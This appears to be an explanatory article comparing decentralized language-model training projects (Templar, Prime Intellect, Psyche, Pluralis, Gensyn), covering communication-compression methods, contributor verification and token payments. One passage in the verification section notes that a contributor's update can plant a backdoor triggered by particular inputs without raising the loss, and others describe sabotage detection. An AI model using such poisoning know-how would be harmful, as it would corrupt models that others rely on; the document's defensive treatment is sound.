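# Templar compared with other decentralized AI training projects: Prime Intellect, Nous Psyche, Pluralis and Gensyn

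## How five projects train language models over the internet

Developers normally train large language models in data centres, where thousands of identical processors share a purpose-built network. Decentralized training uses computers in many places, with many owners, connected over the ordinary internet. Its advocates hope to pool hardware that no single company controls so that people outside the largest laboratories can build large models. Five projects show the main approaches.

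Templar runs on Subnet 3 of Bittensor, a blockchain whose subnets are separate markets for different kinds of computing work. It does pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Templar is permissionless, meaning anyone who meets the technical requirements may contribute computers without approval, and contributors earn crypto tokens based on a score of their work. Its largest model, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Prime Intellect, a company that also rents out computing power, pretrained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 in 2024, then turned to reinforcement learning with INTELLECT-2 in 2025. Psyche is a training network from Nous Research, a developer of open models. Pluralis pretrains models that no contributor holds in full, and Gensyn runs RL Swarm,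 in which many small models learn from one another's answers.

### Why internet links are the obstacle

A language model trains in small steps, each of which starts with the model predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout a batch of text. The software then computes a gradient, which measures how much the error would change with a small change in each parameter, and an optimizer uses it to adjust the parameters. To spread this work over many machines, developers mostly use data parallelism. Each machine holds the whole model and computes a gradient on different text, and the machines average their gradients before updating the parameters.

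A gradient contains one number per parameter. For a 72-billion-parameter model at 32 bits a number, that comes to 288 gigabytes, which each machine has to exchange at every step. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives speeds of up to 3.2 terabits per second for links between data-centre servers, and 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second between the contributors to its own run. Sending 288 gigabytes takes less than a second at the data-centre speed and 77 minutes at 500 megabits per second. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that allowed 20 minutes of computing for every 30 steps, or 40 seconds a step. If the machines in that run had exchanged full gradients at every step at 500 megabits per second, their processors would have spent more than 99% of their time waiting.

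Faster home connections would solve only part of the problem. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary training software also assumes a fixed set of machines that all finish each step together, so if one drops out, the rest stall. Even in data centres, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, and contributors on the internet can also leave whenever they like.

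### Training alone between exchanges: DiLoCo and INTELLECT-1

One remedy is to let each contributor train alone for a while and exchange only the result. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted this older idea to language models in 2023 under the name DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each contributor starts a round from the same parameters, $\theta$, and takes $H$ ordinary steps on its own data, ending with parameters $\theta_r$. The difference is its pseudo-gradient:

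$$\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r$$

The contributors average these differences and apply the average to the shared model as though it were one large gradient. DiLoCo adds momentum at this point, a running sum $m$ of earlier averages that keeps the model moving in the direction on which successive rounds agree. With $R$ contributors, a step size $\alpha$ and a factor $\beta$ below 1 that lets old rounds fade, the update is:

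$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_r, \qquad m \leftarrow \beta m + \bar\Delta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(\bar\Delta + \beta m)$$

Exchanging once every $H$ steps cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of $H$, but the copies drift apart while they train alone, and averaging repairs the drift imperfectly. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a 512-million-parameter model. Ordinary training reached a loss (the average prediction error, so lower is better) of 2.69. DiLoCo with eight workers reached 2.76 when they exchanged every 15 steps and 2.87 when they exchanged every 100. With 32 workers exchanging every 100 steps, it reached 3.05.

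INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 local steps between exchanges. Jaghouar and colleagues also rounded each 32-bit value in the pseudo-gradient to one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits. Sending a quarter of the data a hundredth as often cut traffic 400-fold compared with exchanging full gradients at every step. The contributors' servers passed partial sums around a ring and added them at full precision so that rounding errors did not accumulate. A background program kept measuring link speeds and reordered the ring to avoid the slowest connections.

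### SparseLoCo, step by step

Templar's method, SparseLoCo, keeps DiLoCo's solitary training and throws away most of the pseudo-gradient before sending it. In the Covenant-72B run each contributor $r$ began round $t$ with the shared parameters $\theta^{(t)}$ and took $H = 30$ steps with AdamW, a standard optimizer. It then computed its pseudo-gradient as in DiLoCo:

$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_r^{(t,H)}$$

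To this it added $e_r^{(t)}$, the store of everything it had held back in earlier rounds, scaled by $\beta = 0.95$. From the sum it kept only the largest values, rounded them, and sent them:

$$\hat\Delta_r^{(t)} = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(\beta\, e_r^{(t)} + \Delta_r^{(t)})\big)$$

Top-$k$ divides each matrix of parameters into 64-by-64 squares and keeps the 64 largest of the 4,096 values in each square, by absolute value. $Q$ then rounds each kept value to one of four levels, so that it needs only 2 bits. Templar adopted this rounding scheme from INTELLECT-1 and reduced the number of levels from 256. The receiver also needs each value's position in its square, which takes 12 bits, so positions take up six times as much of the message as the values themselves. Lidin and colleagues calculate that a perfect code could reduce the 12 bits to about 7.4, but they judged that the saving didn't justify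 the extra processing.

Whatever the contributor did not send, including the rounding error, went back into the store for the next round:

$$e_r^{(t+1)} = \beta\, e_r^{(t)} + \Delta_r^{(t)} - \hat\Delta_r^{(t)}$$

Finally every contributor downloaded the others' messages, averaged them, and took the same step, so that all began the next round with an identical model:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\hat\Delta_r^{(t)}$$

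Here $\alpha$ was 1 for most of the run and 0.65 near the end, when progress had begun to slow. The sum includes only the contributors whose work passed Templar's scoring system, Gauntlet, in that round.

For a model with 72 billion parameters, SparseLoCo keeps 64 of every 4,096 values, or about 1.1 billion in total. At 14 bits each, they take up just under 2 gigabytes, about 146 times less than the 288 gigabytes of a dense message. Contributors exchange them only once every 30 steps, so the amount each sends per step falls by a factor of nearly 4,400, compared with 400 for INTELLECT-1. Downloads shrink less because each SparseLoCo contributor collects every other contributor's message separately, whereas INTELLECT-1's ring passes along sums that stay the same size however many servers take part. With 20 contributors, the maximum in the Covenant-72B run, each downloads about 37 gigabytes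 a round. Templar distributed the files through commercial cloud storage because home and office connections usually download faster than they upload.

The store of unsent values makes such heavy pruning workable. Suppose one parameter's pseudo-gradient is 0.3 in every round, and a value must reach 0.8 to be among the 64 largest in its square. Stored values shrink by 5% a round, so the store holds 0.3 after one round and 0.585 after two. In the third round the total reaches 0.856 and the contributor sends it. Small but steady changes are therefore sent after a delay, while changes that keep reversing direction cancel out in the store and those too weak ever to qualify fade.

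That behaviour resembles momentum, and Sarfi and colleagues found that it can replace momentum. When they pruned DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients but kept its shared momentum, results got much worse, probably because the momentum kept repeating the few large values that got through. They then tested whether momentum has to be shared. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.868 with no momentum and 2.760 with the usual shared momentum. When each worker kept its own momentum instead, the loss was 2.759, and it was 2.761 when the largest quarter of that momentum was removed after every round. SparseLoCo's store is also a private running sum that regularly loses its largest entries, so the method drops the shared momentum and uses the store as momentum too.

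### Psyche and DeMo

Psyche exchanges updates at every step and reduces traffic only by making them small. Its optimizer is DeMo (Decoupled Momentum), which Bowen Peng and colleagues published in 2024 and which Nous Research develops further under the name DisTrO. Each contributor adds its new gradient to a private momentum and cuts the momentum into blocks. It then rewrites each block as a sum of waves of different frequencies, using the discrete cosine transform that JPEG compression applies to images. The contributor sends the strongest few waves, subtracts them from its momentum, and keeps the rest for later, much as in SparseLoCo. In DeMo as first published, contributors then combine the waves, convert them back, and move every parameter up or down by the same amount, according to the sign of the result. Psyche's version also reduces each wave to its sign, which takes one bit, before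 sending it.

Templar's own first run, of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, also used DeMo. Templar later moved to SparseLoCo, a closely related method. Sarfi and colleagues note that DeMo without the cosine transform is a special case of SparseLoCo with a single local step, a plain optimizer and a sign-based final update. In their tests, removing the transform but keeping the blocks raised the loss only from 2.83 to 2.87, while removing both raised it to 3.48. With several local steps the transform was slightly harmful, and SparseLoCo leaves it out.

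The same experiments compare the methods by using each to train a 512-million-parameter model with eight workers on 10 billion tokens of text. Each total below is the size of one message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Exchanges | One message | Total sent per worker | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | about 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 15 local steps | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
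| DeMo, 0.78% of values | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 15 local steps, 3.12% of values | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo sends less data than DiLoCo and DeMo and reaches a lower loss, within 0.01 of ordinary training's, though its developers ran the comparison and chose the share of values to send that suited it best. Covenant-72B used a harsher setting, sending 1.56% of values after every 30 local steps. When Sarfi and colleagues trained a small model with 16 workers and the same 1.56%, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.76 against DiLoCo's 2.77 with exchanges every 15 steps, but 2.92 against 2.87 with exchanges every 50. Covenant-72B's interval falls between those two, so SparseLoCo certainly reduces traffic but may not learn better than DiLoCo at the settings Templar used.

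### Splitting the model: Pluralis

The methods described so far require each contributor to hold the whole model. Pluralis founder Alexander Long told Fortune (2025) that this limits the size of model that small machines can train. His company instead uses pipeline parallelism. Each contributor holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its intermediate results, or activations, to whoever holds the next stage. Gradients then travel through the stages in reverse.

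This removes the memory limit but creates a new traffic problem, because activations have to cross the internet many times in each training step, for every piece of text. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives figures for Node0, the company's 7.5-billion-parameter run of September 2025. The activations for one 4,000-token passage would take 5 seconds to cross a 100-megabit link, and about three minutes to get through all 32 layers if each layer were on a different machine. Pruning activations the way SparseLoCo prunes pseudo-gradients does not work well, because each layer builds on the last and the errors accumulate.

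Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, a paper first released as *Protocol Models*, solved this by constraining the model so that its activations are compressible to begin with. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total. After layer $l$ that total is

$$X^l = X^0 + \sum_{i=1}^{l}\left(A^i W_1^i + M^i W_2^i\right)$$

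where $X^0$ represents the input text, $A^i$ and $M^i$ are the results of layer $i$'s two internal parts, and $W_1^i$ and $W_2^i$ are the matrices through which those parts write into the total. Ramasinghe and colleagues force all these writing matrices, in every layer, to share one small set of $k$ directions out of the $d$ available. Let $U$ be the matrix that lists those directions. The layers can then add nothing that lies outside them. The sender subtracts the fixed parts that both machines can look up for themselves, $P$ for the positions of the tokens and $T$ for the tokens, and transmits only

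$$C = (X^l - P - T)\,U$$

from which the receiver recovers the activations exactly:

$$X^l = C\,U^\top + P + T$$

In Pluralis-8B, the company's run of May and June 2026, $d$ was 5,120 and $k$ was about 51, so each token needed about 51 numbers instead of 5,120. For Node0, Snewin's figure of 5 seconds fell to 0.05 seconds.

The recovery is exact because the model can write only in those directions, which may limit what it can learn. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that matrices of this kind drift towards a few directions even during ordinary training, and report that an 8-billion-parameter model spread over four regions learned as fast as data-centre baselines. Avraham and colleagues later found that Pluralis-8B came close to a data-centre run with the same constraint. The comparison tests the effect of unreliable machines and connections, but does not test the effect of the constraint at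 that size.

Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, cut the model into seven stages. Each worker, a contributor's GPU, held one stage. Programs called trainers, which hold no parameters and need no GPU, carried each piece of text through the pipeline. A trainer sent the text to a worker in the first stage, received the activations, and forwarded them to a worker in the next stage, continuing through the last. It then went back through the same workers in reverse so that each could compute gradients for its own layers. Trainers gave more work to faster machines and skipped those that stopped responding. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own machines, and outsiders held only the five in between. For its next run, Pluralis-13B in September 2026, the company replaced the central trainers with direct routing between contributors, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*.

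Several workers held copies of each stage, a smaller-scale form of data parallelism, so the copies had to be kept synchronized. In Node0, workers exchanged compressed gradients at every step, which made everyone wait. In Agora, each worker updated its own copy, and every 20 steps the copies averaged a rotating 5% of their parameters in the background while training continued. Each parameter was therefore averaged once every 400 steps. This delay is acceptable for parameters because they change slowly, whereas a gradient is useful only for the step that produced it.

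### Why reinforcement learning divides differently

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model generates answers (rollouts) to problems, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Generating rollouts takes much of the computing, but it requires neither gradients nor communication between the machines doing it. A contributor downloads a copy of the model, generates answers, and sends back text, which is far smaller than a pseudo-gradient.

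INTELLECT-2 uses this split. Contributors around the world only generate rollouts, which Prime Intellect checks with a method called TOPLOC, and a central cluster makes all the updates to the 32-billion-parameter model. The cluster sends out new parameters through relay servers. It does not wait for every contributor to catch up, so some rollouts come from a slightly outdated model. The two sides can also differ widely in hardware and precision. In a small experiment described in Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, fourteen Macs in four countries generated rollouts at 8-bit precision while a single data-centre GPU did the training at 16-bit. Pluralis found that standard reinforcement-learning software could not handle so large a mismatch and had to adapt its own.

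In Gensyn's RL Swarm, each participant trains its own model, with no central trainer. Participants share their rollouts as text and learn from a mixture of their own rollouts and other people's. Because they exchange only text, their models can differ in size and design, and they don't have to synchronize parameters. Unlike the other projects, however, the swarm does not produce one large model.

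### What a contributor must own

The training method largely determines what hardware a contributor needs. With data parallelism, each contributor needs enough memory to train the entire model. AdamW keeps four numbers for each parameter (the parameter, its gradient and two running averages). At 32 bits each, these take up about 1.15 terabytes for 72 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues expected each contributor to Covenant-72B to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs, which together hold about 1.4 terabytes. Even then, the software had to move SparseLoCo's store of unsent values out of GPU memory while the steps ran and bring it back for the exchange. Sarfi and colleagues call the eight B200s a suggestion and say any hardware with reasonable throughput would work, but a slower machine would have struggled to finish 30 steps in the 20 minutes allowed. INTELLECT-1 trained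 a model a seventh of the size on servers with eight H100s, the previous generation of GPU.

Pluralis asks for far less. It invited anyone with a single 16-gigabyte consumer GPU to join its 2025 run, according to the *node0* project page. The 2026 run has higher requirements. Pluralis' *Requirements* lists a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a stable 200-megabit connection. Pluralis also asks that the machine be in North America, because signals from other continents almost always take longer than the permitted 80 milliseconds to reach its own machines and return.

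## Who may contribute, and how their work is checked

A contributor with suitable hardware might still send random numbers, copy someone else's update to avoid computing their own, or try to damage the model. Projects can screen contributors before they join or check the work they send, and some also keep the most sensitive parts of the job on their own machines.

### Gauntlet: scoring each update

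Anyone may join Templar, so it relies on its scoring system, Gauntlet, to keep bad work out of the model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the version Templar used for its 1.2-billion-parameter model. Each training round ends with a short window in which contributors upload their updates to cloud storage. A validator, a computer that checks other people's work, then reads the updates.

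The validator begins with quick checks on a large number of contributors. It confirms that each one uploaded a file during the window and that the file has the right dimensions and data types. It also tests whether the contributor is working from the current model, because an update computed from an old copy may no longer help. For this test, contributors send two values from each of the model's arrays of parameters, $N$ values in all, and the validator compares them with its own:

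$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}} - \theta_i^{\text{contributor}}\right|$$

Because this run used DeMo, every update moved each parameter by the same amount, $\alpha$. The score, which has a limit of 3, is therefore roughly the number of updates the contributor has missed.

Next comes a slower test on a few randomly chosen contributors. The validator measures the current model's loss $L$ on some text $D$, applies one contributor's update $\Delta_p$ to a copy of the model, and measures the loss again:

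$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \eta\,\Delta_p, D)$$

A positive score means the update reduced the error. The test step $\eta$ is smaller than the step used in real training because a single contributor's update is noisier than the average of many, and larger steps gave inconsistent rankings.

A contributor's LossScore varies a lot between rounds, even if the contributor changes nothing. The contributor's ranking against others in the same round is steadier, so the validator feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. Lidin and colleagues tested this by simulating three contributors. One trained on 400,000 tokens a round, another on 800,000, and the third paused for three rounds and continued from an outdated model. The contributor with more data soon moved ahead in the ratings, and the one with the outdated model fell behind. The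 simulation did not include a copier or a saboteur.

### Catching a copier

Copying is a particular risk because contributors can download one another's updates. Gauntlet therefore assigns each contributor its own text for the round. The validator calculates LossScore on that assigned text and on random text, and keeps a running average of which is higher:

$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{random}})\big)$$

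Suppose the current model has a loss of 2.500 on all text. An honest contributor's update lowers the loss to 2.480 on its assigned text and 2.488 on random text. The improvement is larger on the assigned text (0.020 versus 0.012), so the sign is +1. A copier then uploads the same update under another name. It also improves the loss on random text by 0.012, so both get the same LossScore. But the update was not trained on the copier's assigned text, so the improvement there might be 0.011 in one round and 0.013 in the next, giving −1 and then +1.

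With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a starting value of 0, twenty of these tests would bring the honest contributor's $\mu$ to 0.88. The copier's would stay within 0.1 of zero if its signs alternated, though a lucky streak could raise it for a while. The final score multiplies this average by the OpenSkill rating:

$$\text{PeerScore}_p = \mu_p \times \text{LossRating}_p$$

If both had a rating of 30, the honest contributor would score about 26 and the copier no more than 3. Each failure of the quick checks also multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so four failures in a row cut the score by more than two thirds. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the model included updates from only the 15 highest-scoring contributors. Lidin and colleagues describe the same comparison of assigned and random text for Covenant-72B. They kept slightly more contributors active than each round needed, so that a replacement was ready when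 one left.

### Limiting any one update, and what Gauntlet can miss

A contributor with a high score could still dominate a round by sending very large values. In the smaller run, the software divided each compressed update by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The updates (3, 4) and (300, 400), with norms of 5 and 500, both become (0.6, 0.8). This has little downside when everyone is honest, since contributors who train on random samples of the same text should produce updates of similar size. Covenant-72B scaled updates relative to their median norm instead.

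Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may fail to recognise some malicious behaviour. Even when it recognises such behaviour, one harmful update can enter the model before the contributor's score falls. They considered more elaborate defences from earlier research, but many of these add substantial work or slow down learning. Validators could run the loss test on only five contributors a round, while 15 updates went into the model, so they often relied on a contributor's past rating instead of a fresh test.

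Gauntlet also depends on everyone holding the same model. An earlier version allowed the copies to diverge, and the validator could not tell whether a low score came from a poor update or from a difference between the copies. To keep contributors' copies in sync, the validator with the largest stake published the list of accepted contributors and the reference copy of the model.

### Useful work and prescribed work

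Gauntlet measures whether an update helps but doesn't check how the contributor produced it. Lidin and colleagues consider this an advantage, because contributors can try different data or settings and score higher if they improve on the standard script. In the first half of the smaller run, the loss fell faster per round than in a conventional run, in which 15 workers used the script's default amount of text. Contributors may have found better settings or just processed more text. Templar could not measure how much text each one used, but estimates the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion in the conventional run.

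Verification instead checks whether a contributor carried out a prescribed computation. Contributors cannot improve on that computation, but verification can catch changes that a loss test would miss. For example, an update can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, without increasing the loss on ordinary text.

### INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2

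Lidin and colleagues classify INTELLECT-1 as whitelisted, meaning Prime Intellect approved contributors in advance. INTELLECT-2 was more open. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe the workers who generated rollouts as permissionless and the central training cluster as trusted. Each worker's software tested the machine's hardware and connection, registered on a public ledger, and waited for an invitation from a central program, the orchestrator. These outside workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the training cluster.

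Prime Intellect checked workers' rollouts with TOPLOC. To choose each token, a model first computes numbers called hidden states. The worker's software records a short fingerprint of the final hidden states every 32 tokens and submits it with the text. A trusted validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the results with the fingerprints. The worker had to generate the tokens one at a time, but the validator can process them together, so an audit can be up to 100 times faster than generation. Producing the fingerprints slows generation by about 1%. The comparison allows for small numerical differences between GPUs but still detects a different model, or the same model at lower precision.

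Validators also looked for shortcuts. To stop workers from saving computation by cutting answers short, they required each answer to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. The pattern of token probabilities could show that a smaller model had written the text. To prevent workers from picking easy problems, a formula chose the problems using the worker's address, the training step and the number of rollout files already submitted. Validators audited a random sample of files, usually within a minute, and the system expelled workers whose files failed.

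TOPLOC verifies how a worker generated an answer, but not how good the answer is. Workers also ran the code that the model wrote and reported the resulting rewards. Jaghouar and colleagues list only one check on those rewards, which is that the values fell within set limits.

Contributors had to trust the central cluster. They could use a checksum to confirm that they had downloaded the model the cluster published, but not that the cluster had trained it correctly. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the central orchestrator and the service that finds new workers were possible single points of failure, and they planned to replace them with a peer-to-peer system.

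### Psyche's witnesses and duplicated work

Psyche's contributors do much of the checking. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a coordinator that runs as a program on the Solana blockchain. At each step, the coordinator supplies a random number that determines which text each contributor trains on and which contributors act as witnesses. The witnesses record whose results they have received and report to the coordinator. If too few witnesses report, training pauses and some contributors save a copy of the model.

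Witnesses keep these reports small by using Bloom filters, which are rows of bits that all start at 0. For each result, several functions pick positions in the row, and the witness sets the bits there to 1. Anyone can check for a result by calculating its positions. If any of those bits is 0, the witness did not record the result. If all are 1, it probably did, although other results may have set the same bits. The filter is therefore good evidence that a result arrived, but it does not show whether the contributor computed it correctly.

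To check correctness, Nous Research proposed giving two contributors the same text and comparing their updates. GPUs round numbers differently and contributors' copies of the model vary slightly, so even honest updates will not match exactly and the comparison has to measure similarity. One measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of items the two updates share by the number of distinct items in the two combined. If each update contains 100 items and they share 80, the index is 80/120, or 0.67. A second measure adds up the differences between values, and a third counts the positions at which the updates differ. Each can detect alterations that the others miss.

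It is hard to decide how similar results must be to pass. A strict limit would reject honest work, while a loose one would let an attacker influence the model through many small changes. Nous Research had a theoretical model of verification but wrote that "a practical implementation is still an open problem". It planned to start with a test network for approved contributors and later move to a fully decentralized one. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues still described Consilience, Psyche's 40-billion-parameter pretraining run, as ongoing and whitelisted.

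### Open admission at Pluralis

Pluralis-8B was open to anyone who passed a set of automatic tests, although the run had room for only 60 contributors at a time. Avraham and colleagues describe a central service, the Authorizer, which checked each machine's hardware and connection, confirmed that other machines could reach it, and tested whether it was running an unmodified copy of Pluralis' software. Contributors had to authenticate themselves, so Pluralis could bar anyone who misbehaved. Pluralis accepted only consumer GPUs and one data-centre model, the L40S, for this run.

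Each admitted machine received a signed credential that other machines could verify without contacting the Authorizer. Credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could remove a contributor by refusing to renew their credential. A monitoring program checked that every machine was authorised and serving its assigned part of the model, and that training reports were signed by machines entitled to send them.

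None of this establishes that a contributor's calculations are correct. Pluralis could not directly inspect a contributor's machine once it had joined, and Avraham and colleagues do not describe any step in which another machine repeats its work. The design therefore depends on contributors continuing to run the approved software. To limit their influence, Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, kept four copies of each middle stage on its own machines, and did all the averaging. A newcomer with an outdated copy spent 400 steps receiving averaged parameters and another 100 processing text before its own parameters counted. These measures mainly protect against unreliable machines, and the published experiments test slow connections and sudden departures but not sabotage.

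Pluralis has also developed a method for detecting sabotage, which Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, tested separately. Trusted verifiers sit between the stages and keep a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through. They measure how far each worker's output lies from that average. A verifier flags a worker whose distance $\Gamma$ satisfies

$$|\Gamma - q_2| \geq k\,(q_3 - q_1)$$

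where $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of recent normal distances, and $k$ is usually 1.5. If the percentiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the verifier flags a distance of 1.3 or more, or 0.7 or less. It adjusts $k$ to keep false alarms rare, and bans a worker after five violations or one extreme deviation. Because bad activations can make honest workers further along the pipeline look suspicious, the verifier also warns later verifiers not to blame them.

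SENTINEL detects attackers without repeating workers' computation, which would take up half of the available machines. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with as many as 176 workers. Their detection scores (F1, which penalises both missed attackers and false accusations) were consistently above 90%. Weak attacks sometimes went undetected, but these also affected the loss least. The method assumes that the first and last layers are honest, that attackers make up less than half of each stage, and that only honest workers take part in a warm-up period. Avraham and colleagues do not mention using it in Pluralis-8B. Its verifiers would fit naturally on Agora's central trainers, but Pluralis-13B removed those trainers.

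### Verde: recomputing one disputed operation

Gensyn, like Nous Research, starts by duplicating work, but it makes honest machines produce identical results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system of the same name, in which a client gives the same job to at least two suppliers of computing. If their results match, the client accepts them. If they differ, a referee finds the first point of disagreement and repeats only that part of the job.

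Ordinary GPU software makes exact matches unlikely. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. Gensyn's RepOps library fixes the order of operations so that different GPUs produce the same bits. This adds about 60% overhead to training or running a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 GPU.

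Suppose two suppliers disagree about a training run of 8,000 steps. Each has saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps, and sends the referee a hash of each checkpoint, a short string that changes if the data changes. The referee finds the first checkpoint at which the hashes differ, and both suppliers rerun the 400 steps before it, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. One more round narrows the dispute to a single step. In total, each supplier repeats less than 6% of the original work.

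A training step contains many operations, such as matrix multiplications. The suppliers next send hashes for the operations in the disputed step, including their inputs and outputs. The referee checks that these agree with the earlier checkpoint hashes, finds the first operation on which the suppliers differ, and recomputes it. This can take about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the client can act as referee even if it can't train the model itself. Gensyn's *Verde* suggests that a blockchain program or a group of verifiers could also act as referee.

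Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one supplier is honest. If all are dishonest, the client may accept a wrong result, and no dispute will begin if they all submit the same one. The guarantee also requires at least two suppliers to do the whole job. With the 60% overhead from RepOps, this takes about 3.2 times as much compute as an ordinary run. A cryptographic proof of correct computation would take far more, which Arun and colleagues estimate at 10,000 times the compute of the original computation or higher.

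Verde suits jobs that the client can specify completely in advance. It does not suit Templar, which lets contributors change their data and settings, or RL Swarm, in which participants train their own models. Gensyn has also applied RepOps to running finished models. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, describes software that issues each answer with a receipt, which another person can verify by running the same job. Gensyn's home page, *machines that predict the future*, gives REE's release date as 17 March 2026, and most of the later company news there concerns prediction markets.

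### Whom each system has to trust

The Psyche row includes checks that Nous Research had proposed but not yet put into practice when it described the design.

| Project | Who may join | What the checks cover | Who checks | Who must be honest for the computation to be sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar | Anyone who can keep up with the run | Timing, format, model version, effect on loss, use of assigned text | Validators | Validators, and enough accepted contributors to outweigh any bad updates that escape detection |
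| INTELLECT-1 | Contributors whom Prime Intellect approved | Approval before joining | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect and the approved contributors |
| INTELLECT-2 | Anyone with suitable hardware, for generating rollouts only | Model used, token choice, problem selection, file format, range of rewards | Trusted validators | Validators, the training cluster and the central services, and workers when they report rewards |
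| Psyche | Approved contributors first, with open access planned | Arrival of results; similarity of duplicated work (proposed) | Other contributors | The approved contributors, until verification works in practice |
| Pluralis-8B | Anyone who passes the admission tests, up to 60 at a time | Hardware, connection, software, credentials, assigned stage | Pluralis | Pluralis, the trainers, and contributors in the middle stages |
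| Gensyn's Verde | Any supplier of computing | Exact match between results, then the first disputed operation | The client compares results and a referee settles disputes | The referee and at least one supplier for each job |

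## Payment, ownership of the model, and control of the run

Gauntlet's scores also decide how Templar divides its payments. The validator subtracts the lowest score from every score, squares what remains, and divides each square by the sum of all the squares. For a contributor $p$ with score $s_p$, the share is:

$$x_p = \frac{(s_p - s_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (s_k - s_{\min})^2}$$

Scores of 4, 3 and 1 are 3, 2 and 0 above the lowest. Their squares are 9, 4 and 0, which add up to 13, so the contributors receive 69%, 31% and 0%. Without squaring, they would receive 60%, 40% and 0%.

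Lidin and colleagues square the scores to discourage people from splitting their hardware across many entries. They would prefer someone with ten GPUs to produce one good update than to register ten weak contributors. But squaring does not guarantee that the single update earns more. If ten entries each score 1 above the lowest score, their squares add up to 10, so a single combined entry has to score more than about 3.2 above the lowest to earn more.

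Under the formula, every contributor who scores above the minimum earns something, including those who rank too low for their updates to be used in the model.

### Validators, stake and Yuma consensus

Several validators can score the same contributors. Each validator commits stake, which it can lose for dishonest or faulty work. A procedure called Yuma consensus combines the payments they propose. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) explains that the procedure finds the stake-weighted median proposal for each contributor and cuts outlying proposals back to that median.

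Suppose validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake propose to give a contributor 30%, 28% and 90% of the payments. The weighted median is 30%, so Yuma consensus counts the 90% as 30%. The stake-weighted average is then 29.3%, compared with 44.3% if the 90% counted in full. A validator who exaggerates a friend's score achieves little. The validator also loses income, because validators earn more when their scores agree with the others'. However, anyone with more than half the stake can set the median alone.

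Under the rules Lui and Sun describe, contributors and validators each receive 41% of the new crypto tokens and the subnet's owner receives 18%. Holders of TAO, Bittensor's main token, can add their stake to a validator's and share its earnings.

Stake gave more direct control in Templar's smaller run, where the validator with the most stake supplied the checkpoints and the list of accepted contributors. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement for simplicity and suggest that later versions could decentralize it.

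### Does Bittensor reward good work?

Lui and Sun of FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, tested whether earnings on Bittensor followed performance. They collected 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets on all 64 active subnets. They measured performance with Bittensor's trust scores, which reflect how much validators agree about a contributor, or how closely a validator's own scores match the median. They calculated correlations within each subnet, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

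| Group | Stake and earnings | Performance and earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 |
| Contributors | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Stake predicted earnings far better than performance did. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and in over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority. Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor mainly rewards wealth. They propose limiting the stake that counts for any one wallet and tying payments more closely to performance.

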